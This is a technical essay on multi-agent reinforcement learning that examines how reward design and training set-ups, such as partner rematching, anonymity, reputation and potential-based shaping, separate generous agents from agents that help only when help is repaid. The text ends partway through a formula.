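# Designing rewards that separate cooperation from repaid reciprocity in trained agents

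## Cooperation, generosity and reciprocity in agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by scoring the results of their actions with a number called the reward and making the actions that led to higher scores more likely. When several agents learn this way in a shared environment, some learn to give up something of their own to help others. This can happen because the other agents' outcomes count in the reward, or because helping brings the helper some later benefit. Behavior during training often doesn't show which. For example, two agents might each help a partner in 95 of every 100 training rounds. If the designer then changes the environment so that the partner can receive help but not give it, one agent might keep helping while the other stops. This difference didn't appear in training because every partner there could return the help.

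### How an agent learns from reward

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. It takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action; in most recent work it is a neural network. At every time step the agent acts, the environment changes and a reward arrives. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

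$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent i at step t, and the expectation averages over chance. A reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return when γ = 0.99 and almost nothing when γ = 0.9. The choice of γ matters for reciprocity because repayment comes after the help that earned it.

The usual model for more than one agent is the Markov game, as described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all players' actions, and a separate reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Often each player sees only part of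 the state.

Every agent in such a game has to learn while the others' behavior changes, because they are learning too. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "naive learner" for an agent that ignores this and treats the other players as part of the environment. A naive learner can still learn to reciprocate if its partner already repays help. Enough experience of the higher rewards that follow helping can teach it to do so, without a model of the partner.

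### The donation game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The simplest example for present purposes is the donation game. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c = 1 to give the other a benefit b = 3. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
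| **Player helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, from 3 to 2 if the partner helps and from 0 to −1 if the partner doesn't. So if an agent's reward is its own payoff and it meets each partner only once, training pushes it towards never helping. Two such agents end up with 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by both helping.

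Du and colleagues give the general conditions in terms of four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation (here 2), P for mutual defection (0), T for defecting against a cooperator (3) and S for cooperating against a defector (−1). "Defecting" means not cooperating. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S. Players must also be tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The donation game has both temptations.

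This definition is looser than the one above and includes games such as the stag hunt, which has fear but no greed. In the review's version of the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector only 3. An agent with a reliable partner therefore gets the most reward for itself by cooperating, immediately and without any repayment. So cooperation in a stag hunt is very weak evidence of generosity, whereas in the donation game the helper always gives up some reward.

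### Reasons to help

Repayment is any later benefit an agent receives because it helped. An agent is generous when it gives up environment reward, the payoff the game itself gives, to help another and has no repayment to expect. The definition uses environment reward because training pushes an agent towards whatever raises its total reward, so a well-trained agent would hardly ever count as generous if the loss had to be in total reward.

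Direct reciprocity is helping a partner who has helped you or will probably help you back. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971, under the name reciprocal altruism, that natural selection could favour help that at first reduces the helper's own fitness, if the recipient was likely enough to return it later. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport introduced into game theory. A player using it helps in the first round, then copies the partner's previous move.

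How likely is likely enough? Suppose the donation game repeats, and after each round the same two agents meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Against a tit-for-tat partner, an agent that always helps earns b − c in every round, which comes to (b − c)/(1 − δ) on average over the whole encounter. An agent that never helps earns b once and nothing afterwards. Helping does better when

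$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} > b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \delta > \frac{c}{b}.$$

For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is one third. At δ = 0.5, always helping earns 4 on average and never helping earns 3. At δ = 0.2, always helping earns 2.5 on average and never helping earns 3. The rule follows because helping gives up c now and, with probability δ, gains b in the next round.

The rule gives the condition under which repeated meetings can sustain help, but it doesn't guarantee that help will start. Against a partner that never helps, never helping is best at any δ, so two agents that both begin by withholding help may well continue to do so. A learning agent also discounts future reward by a factor γ. If each round is one time step, the next round counts for γδ in the return, and the condition becomes γδ > c/b. An agent trained with γ = 0.3 would have no incentive to reciprocate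 in this game, even with a partner it was certain to meet again.

Indirect reciprocity is help that earns the helper a reputation, which third parties then reward. It can support help only if q > c/b, which is the earlier rule with δ replaced by q, the probability of knowing somebody's reputation. Even when a designer ensures that no two agents meet twice, help can still be repaid if later partners can see the record.

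Some helping follows the partner's conduct without following the payoff. Conditional cooperation is cooperating only with those who cooperate, whether or not it pays. Strong reciprocity adds punishment: a strong reciprocator cooperates with cooperators and pays to punish the rest, even where neither brings any later benefit (critics dispute how far the laboratory evidence for this in humans carries over to life outside the laboratory). The dispositions come apart only in particular situations:

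| Disposition | Partner has helped, more rounds likely | Partner has helped, known last round | Partner has refused to help, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity that depends on repayment | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| Conditional cooperation | Helps | Helps | Does not help |
| Unconditional generosity | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The conditional cooperator's help in the last round counts as generosity on the definition above, though it goes only to partners who have earned it. This makes the two agents at the start harder to interpret. A conditional cooperator may or may not treat a partner that cannot repay like one that refuses to. So the agent that stopped helping might depend on repayment, or it might follow a rule of helping only those who help.

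Du and colleagues make a related distinction between training methods. Rewards they call altruistic favour prosocial acts regardless of what other agents do, while methods in the tit-for-tat family make an agent's prosocial acts depend on how the others act.

### Behaviour, reward and motive

People use "cooperative" to describe what an agent does, the reward function its designer wrote, and whatever the agent has learned to pursue. These can differ, and I think most of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

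Behaviour is what the agent does in a given set of situations, such as how often it helps in training. The reward function, which the designer writes, contains the environment reward and often an intrinsic reward, a term added to shape what the agent learns. An intrinsic reward that depends on other agents' outcomes is an other-regarding reward. In the simplest case, the agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times its partner's payoff, where λ is the weight on others. The motive is what the trained policy tends to bring about, including in situations that did not occur in training. "Motive" is shorthand for this pattern in the policy and does not imply that the agent has feelings.

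An agent's behaviour does not reveal its reward function. With a tit-for-tat partner and δ = 0.5, an agent has an incentive to help whether its reward is only its own payoff or also includes its partner's.

The reward function also doesn't determine the motive, because training corrects a policy only in situations that arise during training. Suppose an agent rewarded for its own payoff meets only tit-for-tat partners. "Always help" and "help whoever helped last" earn it the same return, apart from small differences caused by random exploration, so it could learn either. If it learns "always help", it will keep helping a partner that cannot repay, even though its reward never included anyone else's payoff. Conversely, an agent whose reward gives others' payoffs a large weight λ could learn to help only those who help, if it trains only among reciprocators.

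That second agent would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. Reward misspecification, by contrast, is a mismatch between what is rewarded and what the designer wants. A designer who wants partners to be better off but rewards each act of help has misspecified the reward. An agent that earns the reward by "helping" partners who gain nothing is reward hacking, which means scoring highly while failing to do what the designer wanted. Fixing misspecification requires changing the reward, while fixing misgeneralisation may require new training situations with the same reward.

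The field's use of words for emotions is unhelpful here because the words describe terms in a reward function. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added two penalties to the environment reward, one for earning more than others, which it likened to guilt, and one for earning less, which it likened to envy. The paper also tested giving directly, in a small game where one agent could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to another agent's room. Agents with only the environment reward did not give, as a selfish agent would not. Agents with the guilt term pressed the button significantly more often, although pressing could only lower their own environment reward.

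This giving meets the definition of generosity because the recipient could not repay it. It is decent evidence that the reward function changed the behaviour. But with the guilt term, giving could increase an agent's total reward in that game, so the result does not show what the same agents would do for a different partner in a different game.

### Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room

In the donation game, an agent helps by making a single choice. In games with many steps, it has to learn both whether and how to help, and the effect on others may come much later.

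Clean Up is a public goods problem on a grid. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, five agents collect apples worth 1 each. Waste builds up in a river away from the apple field. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so an agent has to clean it first, and an agent at the river leaves the apples to the others. Agents can also fine each other, in which case the agent that fines loses 1 and the target loses 50. Willis and colleagues used a seven-agent version in which pollution by default builds up faster than a single agent can clear it, so one helpful agent among free-riders will struggle. Cleaning isn't a pure gift, because the cleaner can walk to the field afterwards and eat some of the apples it made possible.

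In Commons Harvest, by contrast, cooperating means taking fewer apples. Apples are again worth 1, and they regrow faster when other apples are nearby. Hughes and colleagues set the chance of regrowth per step at 5% with three or more apples close by, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so a patch never regrows once an agent takes its last apple. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes three layouts. Open has no protected areas, Closed puts the apples in rooms that one player can defend, and Partnership puts them in rooms that take two players to defend. Clean Up and Commons Harvest both belong to Melting Pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games for training and more than 250 scenarios for testing agents with unfamiliar partners.

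Agents can learn restraint in Commons Harvest without generosity or a reciprocating partner. Willis and colleagues trained each agent only on its own reward, starting with one player and adding more in stages. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs. With five to seven, they stripped the patches and the harvest collapsed. Willis and colleagues explain that each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss as the group grows. In the small groups, holding back increased an agent's own later harvest, but an observer who saw only the well-kept apples could easily have credited the agents with concern for one another.

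Escape Room is much smaller. Yang, Li and colleagues built it for *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), with three positions: a start, a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door gets +10 and ends the game, but the door opens only while a set number of other agents pull the lever, and each of them gets −1. With two agents, one of whom must pull the lever, the highest total reward is 9. With five agents, two of whom must pull, it is 28 (three exits and two pulls), the optimum in the experiments of *IQ-Flow* (2023), a paper on inducing cooperation among self-interested agents.

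Escape Room is a cleaner setting for generosity than Clean Up because the game gives the agent at the lever nothing back. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, ordinary agents trained on their own rewards failed at the game, either staying at the start or heading for a closed door. The agents that succeeded could also learn to give rewards to one another. The agent that ended up at the lever received these rewards for pulling it, and the designers had set the maximum at 2, more than enough to make up for the 1 it lost by pulling.

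## Finding and removing the ways training repays help

The payments in Escape Room were easy to see because the designers built them into the game. Repayment usually arises unintentionally from features of the training set-up, such as who meets whom, what the agents can remember and whether their partners are still learning. A designer who wants to know why an agent helps has to find those features and decide which to remove.

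### What one act of help is worth

Take the donation game against a tit-for-tat partner, with δ = 0.9, so that an encounter lasts ten rounds on average. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so the agent only ever faces a partner about to help or a partner about to refuse. If it always responds to the same situation in the same way, it can do one of three things:

- Always helping earns 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.
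- Always refusing earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, for a total of 3.
- Alternating, starting with a refusal, earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, for a total of (3 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 11.

The totals for always helping and always refusing match the general repeated-game payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, where mutual cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) and defecting against a reciprocator is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

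It's more useful to calculate the value of a single act of help. Helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and, with probability 0.9, raises it by 3 in the next round, so each act is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. The agent receives the partner's opening gift of 3 whatever it does. With ten acts of help, the total is 3 + 17 = 20, as above. For any δ, an act is worth −1 + 3δ, so a selfish agent, whose reward is only its own payoff, does best by helping whenever δ exceeds the familiar threshold of 1/3.

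Suppose the agent instead puts a weight λ on its partner's payoff and the two meet for a single round. Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so helping is worth −1 + 3λ to the agent, and it helps when λ exceeds 1/3. In both cases the threshold is c/b, the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain. A chance δ of getting 3 back adds 3δ to the value of helping, just as a weight λ on the partner's gain adds 3λ, so training can produce the same behaviour from either.

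When both are present, one act of help to a tit-for-tat partner is worth

$$-1 + 3\delta + \lambda(3 - \delta).$$

We subtract λδ because returning the help reduces the partner's reward by 1, and that reduction now counts in the agent's reward too. The table gives the value of one act of help for a selfish agent and for an agent with λ = 0.5.

| Situation | Selfish agent | Agent with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
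| Tit-for-tat partner, δ = 0.9 | +1.7 | +2.75 |
| Tit-for-tat partner, known last round | −1 | +0.5 |
| Single meeting | −1 | +0.5 |
| Partner who never helps | −1 | +0.5 |
| Partner who always helps | −1 | +0.5 |

If training consists only of the situation in the top row, both agents do best by helping in every round, so we can't tell them apart however much training data we have. In every other row, the selfish agent does best by refusing and the other agent does best by helping. This includes the row where the partner always helps, because the partner's help doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent loses none of that help by refusing.

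An agent with λ = 0.2 also refuses to help in a single meeting, where helping is worth −0.4 to it, but against tit-for-tat it needs a δ of only about 0.14 for helping to be worthwhile. So an agent that stops helping when repayment stops might still put some weight on others, but too little to make helping worthwhile without repayment.

A foreseeable last round can also remove the repayment for help in earlier rounds. A selfish partner that is learning will refuse to help in any last round it can foresee, so help in the round before earns nothing back, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This happens only if the agents can tell that the end is near. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, stopped every game after 100 rounds and still treated it as a good approximation to an endless one, given the small networks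 they trained. So besides fixing the game's length in the code, the designer has to show the agent how many rounds remain and check that its behaviour depends on that number.

### Where repayment comes from

Tit-for-tat is only the most obvious source of repayment. The main channels are these:

| Channel | How help comes back | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The partner | The partner helps later because the agent helped earlier | Single-round episodes; random rematching; hidden identity and history; partners who never help or always help |
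| Reputation | Other agents see the record and help, or choose, those with a good one | Hide the record from later partners; assign partners at random |
| A shared team reward | The group's score rises, and the helper receives that score | Pay each agent its own payoff |
| Partners who learn from being helped | Help changes a partner's policy, and the partner then helps more | Partners with fixed, unconditional behaviour |

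Each remedy removes only some of the ways training repays help. Single-round episodes stop a partner from responding within the game, but later partners may still see the record. Hiding the record doesn't prevent help from shifting a partner's policy over training.

A team reward repays help even if no one responds to it. If both players of the donation game receive the sum of the two payoffs, an act of help that lowers the helper's own payoff by 1 raises its reward by 2. Team rewards also make free-riding hard to detect, a problem that belongs with the discussion of other rewards that count what happens to others. An observer who rewards visible help also repays it, and this case needs separate treatment because the observer is often the designer.

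Avoiding punishment also counts as repayment. An agent in Clean Up might clean to escape fines. It can also benefit directly from the game, by eating apples after it cleans. Shuffling partners or hiding names won't remove that benefit, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's decision. To remove it, the designer would have to keep the helper away from what the help produces, or choose a game like Escape Room.

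### Shuffling partners

Random rematching is a common way to weaken repayment from a partner, though it takes a larger pool than one might think if the agents can recognise one another. Suppose that each partner remembers what the agent did at their last meeting and copies it at the next, that the game goes on with probability 0.9 after each round, and that the agent meets one of n possible partners at random every round. The expected repayment for one act of help is then

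$$3 \times \frac{0.9/n}{0.1 + 0.9/n}.$$

With one possible partner, this is 2.7, as before. With three it is 2.25, well above the cost of 1, and it falls to 1 only at n = 18. So most of the repayment remains in a pool of four agents who remember each other. Hiding identities would prevent repayment at any pool size, since a partner can't return help to an agent it doesn't recognise.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) compared random pairing with free choice of partner. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They played a prisoner's dilemma that paid 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent cooperated, it got 0 and the defector got 4. Each agent's only reward was its own payoff.

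Under random pairing, the agents soon learned to defect and never learned any cooperative strategy. When each agent instead chose its partner after seeing everyone's last move, nearly all of them defected at first. From about 2,500 episodes, agents picked out cooperators and exploited them, and from about 5,000 they began to retaliate against exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played something close to tit-for-tat.

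These agents were selfish throughout. Cooperation benefited them because others chose cooperators more often, which gave cooperators more chances to earn reward. An evaluator who saw only the final population could easily have mistaken it for a generous one. Two Q-learners who repeatedly played only each other learned to defect every time, even though they could have repaid each other's cooperation directly. A failure to cooperate therefore doesn't show that a training set-up gives agents no way to repay help.

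Keeping the same partner can matter even when no agent can respond to what the other does. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which pairs of agents set prices in simulated markets. Cooperation here means that both agents keep prices high, which is good for them and bad for their customers. In each run, four agents either kept the same rival throughout or changed rivals at random after every episode. In half of the runs, agents could not see their rival's past prices. Agents set prices using tabular Q-learning in every condition.

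Keeping the same rival raised profits by 0.27 averaged over training, on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a monopoly, and did so in all twenty paired runs. By the end of training, the effect had grown to 0.52 when agents could not see each other's prices, but had mostly disappeared and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they could. This comparison wasn't part of the registered plan, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main result. The main effect also appeared in all 25 further sets of runs with ordinary Q-learners, which lacked the small language model attached to these agents.

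An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a price cut, so the threat of punishment did not keep these prices high. Arslan and colleagues tested the explanation that two learners who meet repeatedly learn from the same sequence of prices, so their estimates of the value of high prices drift upwards together. About half of the study's predictions were in the right direction, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

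This result makes generosity harder to detect from behaviour. In the hidden-price runs with a fixed rival, a substantial price cut would have raised the agent's profit immediately, with no response from the rival, from 80% of the starting points tested. By not cutting prices, the agents gave up profit and benefited a rival that couldn't reward them for it. Their behaviour looks generous, but they were rewarded only for their own profit and had probably learned a poor estimate of what was good for them.

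So it seems wise to shuffle partners as well as hide history. Plain Q-learners with one permanent rival earned 0.23 more than fully rematched ones. Those with about three permanent rivals earned only 0.05 more, and the interval for that difference included zero. Shuffling does nothing in a pool of two, because each learner gets the same partner back, and Arslan and colleagues found no effect of rematching in that case. A plain learner that trained for a million rounds with changing rivals and hidden prices ended with profits of −0.09, slightly below the competitive level.

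### Hiding identities and records

The rule for updating a public record partly determines whether the record sustains cooperation among learning agents. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 Q-learners at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could see its own reputation and its partner's, and a central rule updated reputations after each round. The agents learned to cooperate under Stern Judging, a rule that gives an agent a good reputation for cooperating with a partner who has a good reputation or defecting against one who has a bad reputation. They also learned to cooperate under a milder rule, Simple Standing, which gives a bad reputation only for defecting against a partner with a good reputation.

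Under the other rules, the population collapsed into mutual defection. One of these rules simply gave agents a good mark for cooperating and a bad mark for defecting. It also gave a bad mark to an agent that refused to help a defector, which may be why it failed. Under both successful rules, cooperation took over only once enough agents were already treating partners according to their reputations.

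Earlier results were less encouraging. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) describes a previous study in which reputation alone did not bring simple learners to cooperate, though it worked once the researchers added an intrinsic reward or some fixed agents that followed the norm. Chiva Gil attributes the difference to the learning algorithm and to how the agents represent their situation. A designer who wants to exclude repayment shouldn't rely on weak learners failing to discover it, since a better algorithm might do so in the same environment.

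Reputation can also enter the reward directly. In the method of Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, neighbours score each agent between 0 and 1, and the score P scales part of its payoff:

$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{env}} + P(1-\beta)\, r_{\text{env}}.$$

With β = 0.5, an agent that earns 2 from the game receives a reward of 2 if its reputation is perfect and 1 if its reputation is zero. Hiding reputation scores from other players wouldn't remove reputation's effect on reward, because the reward function still uses the scores. Setting β = 1 removes the effect and leaves a purely selfish learner.

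In the most direct test of anonymity in a complex game, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Clean Up in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. In the identifiable version, each of the five players had its own colour and the agents could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous version, the other players all looked alike and the agents received corrupted information about contributions. Agents cleaned far more when identifiable, and so did the 120 people who played the same game.

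However, this doesn't show that ordinary selfish agents clean in order to be repaid, because these agents had an added intrinsic reward for reputation. The reward was mainly a penalty for cleaning less than the group average, and making the agents anonymous scrambled the information that this penalty depends on. Hughes and colleagues point out that standard self-interested agents generally don't learn to cooperate in social dilemmas without some such addition. The experiment is good evidence that anonymity can switch off a reputation incentive, but weaker evidence about where such incentives come from.

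Hughes and colleagues also argue that anonymity should make no difference to agents whose intrinsic reward depends on how payoffs are distributed across the group, because such a reward doesn't use anyone's identity. They didn't test this. If they're right, an easy check would be to train the same agent with and without names. A large fall in helping without names would suggest that the help depended on reputation or on partners recognising each other. Help that survives anonymity could still be conditional cooperation because, as they note, agents that imitate how "nice" others are being don't need names either.

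### Changing the mix of partners

Partners who never help and partners who always help remove repayment without changing the rules of the game, because nothing the agent does affects what it gets from them. Their behaviour has to be unconditional, because a fixed strategy can still repay help. Tit-for-tat is fixed, and it repays every act of help. The norm-following agents in the experiments of Orzan and colleagues are also fixed, and they repay help by cooperating only with partners in good standing. Adding either kind of agent to a population increases the repayment for help.

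Weis and colleagues trained agents with a mix of partners that created reciprocity. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, spending half of their episodes with other learners and half with partners that followed random fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners were selfish and had no information about which kind of partner they faced, but they ended up cooperating.

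When the researchers removed the random partners and trained learners only against each other, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same thing happened when the random partners stayed but each agent could see what kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in steps. They first trained an agent against random strategies, so it had to work out during the game how its partner behaved and adapt. They then trained a new agent against the first, and it learned to exploit that adaptation by steering the first agent into cooperating while taking the larger share for itself. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

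Across all the random strategies, helping makes the partner's next move more helpful about as often as less helpful, so a measurement averaged over the whole pool would show no repayment. But an agent that can identify its partner within an episode can still gain by helping those that repay. Freezing a partner's network doesn't necessarily stop the partner from learning, because a network with memory can adapt to the agent during the game. Hiding a partner's identity in a long episode forced the agents to infer it and adapt, the opposite of what a designer might want. Hidden identity seems much safer in single-round episodes, where there is no history to learn from.

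An agent trained only with unconditional partners has no experience of reciprocators and may be easy to exploit. Du and colleagues argue that an agent needs to meet sufficiently diverse behaviour in training to cooperate with like-minded strangers and resist exploitation by others. But each reciprocator added to the training pool restores some repayment for helping. At δ = 0.9, if a fraction p of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest are unconditional, a selfish agent that helps everybody gains −1 + 2.7p per act, which is positive once p exceeds about 37%. A selfish agent that can recognise the reciprocators gains by helping them however small p is.

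In Melting Pot, researchers may train agents in a game however they like, but the agents meet the test partners only at the end, when they can no longer learn. The trained agents are the majority in "resident" tests and the minority in "visitor" tests. The prisoner's dilemma tests include unconditional cooperators, defectors and "grim" reciprocators that never cooperate again after a single defection. In Clean Up, the test partners include altruists, free-riders, agents that take turns and agents that clean only if others do.

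*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with new partners than agents trained on their own rewards. So helpfulness learned among teammates with a shared reward may not carry over to strangers. However, the main Melting Pot score is the trained agents' own average return, which can be high even if they help no one. In the donation game with partners who always help, for example, an agent scores 3 per round if it refuses to help and 2 if it helps.

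For questions about generosity, how well the test partners do is more relevant, and Agapiou and colleagues suggest it as a secondary measure. Another Melting Pot test fills every place in the game with copies of a single policy. This reverses the ranking in the donation game, where helpers now get 2 each and refusers get 0, but it gives little evidence of how a policy treats strangers.

A fall in cooperation with new partners is ambiguous too. When Arslan and colleagues paired agents with a different rival from the one they had trained with, profits fell by 0.18. They then tested plain Q-learners against complete strangers. Profits fell by 0.28 for those trained with a permanent rival and by 0.18 for those trained with changing rivals, but the difference was too uncertain to interpret. Much of the drop may simply come from meeting a new partner.

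### Subtracting the repayment

A designer who can't change who meets whom could instead estimate the repayment and subtract it from the reward, though this is not an established training method. For example, against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, one act of help is worth −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 to a selfish agent. Subtracting the 2.7 leaves −1, the same as in a single meeting, so the agent now has an incentive to refuse.

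This calculation is easy only because the partner's rule is known. Suppose the partner is a grim reciprocator instead. Helping in every round is still worth 20, but one refusal ends the partner's help for good and leaves the agent with 3. An act of help is now worth 17, which is 18 in repayment minus the cost of 1. A designer who assumed tit-for-tat and subtracted 2.7 would leave an incentive of 14.3 to help.

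Even with the right partner, there is little room for error. The λ = 0.5 agent values helping a tit-for-tat partner at 2.75, so subtracting 2.7 leaves it an incentive of only 0.05. Any estimate between 1.7 and 2.75 would make the selfish agent refuse and the generous agent help, but the true figure of 2.7 is so near the top of that range that a slight overestimate would train the generous agent to refuse too. The margin is small because returning the help costs the partner 1, and the generous agent's reward includes that cost. Subtracting the partner's whole response, including this cost, would restore the incentive of 0.5 from a single meeting, but would require estimating how the response affects both the agent and its partner.

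In a simulator, one could estimate repayment by running the game twice from the same point, with and without help, and comparing what the agent earns later. Arslan and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure punishment, but didn't feed the result back into training. They froze the agents, let prices settle, then ran one branch normally and another in which one firm had to undercut its rival, and watched for 25 rounds.

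Much of what looked like punishment in these tests was a rival acting in its immediate self-interest, since a firm will usually lower its price when undercut. Where the rival could see the price cut, immediate self-interest accounted for between a third and a half of the response. The rival's reason matters to anyone who wants to know whether the agents have learned to reciprocate, though it may not matter to a designer who only wants to know what the helper gets back.

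Freezing the agents also leaves out repayment that comes through learning. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that the consequences of an action lie partly in what other agents learn from it, and that a record of play doesn't capture this unless one knows when and how they are learning. To include it, a designer would have to rerun part of the training with and without each act of help, which would take a great deal of computation. Reward hacking is also a risk, because training will push the agent towards helping in situations where the estimate of repayment is too low. Removing the repayment from the environment will therefore usually be easier than correcting for it in the reward.

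### Why potential-based shaping cannot help

Potential-based reward shaping is a well-known way to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward at each step

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. Moving to a state with higher potential brings a bonus, and leaving that state later takes the bonus away. Over a whole sequence of steps, everything in between cancels, leaving only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and where it finished.

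In the donation game, suppose the designer assigns a potential of 5 to every state in which the agent has just helped, and treats the 0.9 chance of another round as the discount. Helping brings an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. In the next round the agent leaves that state and loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so helping is still worth 1.7 against tit-for-tat and −1 against a partner who never helps.

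It wouldn't help to base the potential on the partner's payoffs either. The agent would receive a bonus as the partner's total went up, but it would have to hand the bonus back by the end. (In a game that ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the last bonus is never taken back, and the designer has added a real payment for help.)

The same holds when several agents learn together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Devlin and Kudenko with showing in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any shaping term without this form may change the equilibria of some game. The guarantee makes potential-based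 shaping safe, but it also means such shaping can't stop a selfish agent from helping when help is repaid, or make it help when help isn't repaid.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts this with adding the other agent's reward to an agent's own. If both players of a prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of their two rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, because the new rewards make it a different game.

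Shaping can still change which equilibrium agents learn in practice, even though it preserves all of them. At δ = 0.9, the equilibria of the repeated donation game include two agents that both play tit-for-tat and two that both always refuse. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen performance. If a shaped population cooperates more, it may have only found the reciprocal equilibrium more easily, and its cooperation may depend on repayment as much as before.

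The guarantee also requires the shaping term and the learning algorithm to use the same discount. The experiments in *SAT-MARL* mostly used 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning, with negligible practical effect, but the mismatch could matter in the donation game. With a potential of k for having just helped, the agent gains k at once and loses k one step later, which is discounted to 0.95k, so each act of help earns an extra 0.05k. If k is above 20, this exceeds the cost of 1, and a selfish agent would learn to help a partner who never helps back. An evaluator could easily mistake this effect of the mismatched discounts for generosity.

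Once the discounts are matched and help can no longer be repaid, each act of help lowers a selfish agent's payoff by 1 and brings it nothing in return. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* notes that defection is the only stable outcome of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the randomly paired learners in work by Anastassacos and colleagues did learn to defect. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff will learn to refuse to help if it learns well. It would keep helping only if its reward included what happens to its partner.

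## Rewarding an agent for what happens to others

A designer can include other agents' payoffs in an agent's reward by adding them to its own payoff or comparing them with it. Either method can make a selfish learner cooperate in training, but the two lead to different behaviour towards a partner who refuses to help.

### The main formulas

Let $r_i$ be agent i's own payoff and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ the average payoff of the other agents, which in a pair is simply the partner's payoff. The simplest other-regarding reward gives this average a fixed weight:

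$$u_i = r_i + \lambda\,\bar{r}_{-i}.$$

Averaging the other agents' payoffs weakens the incentive to help in larger groups. If an agent in a group of five gives one other agent a benefit of 3, the average of the other four payoffs rises by only 0.75. λ must then exceed 4/3 before the agent will help, compared with 1/3 in a pair. If the designer adds up the other payoffs instead, the threshold stays at 1/3 for any group size.

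Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, uses an angle φ to fix the ratio of own to others' outcomes:

$$u_i = \cos\varphi\; r_i + \sin\varphi\;\bar{r}_{-i}.$$

Dividing the reward by cos φ gives others' rewards a fixed weight of λ = tan φ. An agent with φ = 0 is selfish, and one with φ = 45° weights others' rewards as much as its own. In a single donation game, the agent helps once φ exceeds about 18°.

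Confusingly, the same name also covers a different reward. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, describe a version that sets a target angle θ* and penalises the agent for missing it:

$$u_i = r_i - w\,\left|\,\theta^* - \arctan(\bar{r}_{-i}/r_i)\,\right|.$$

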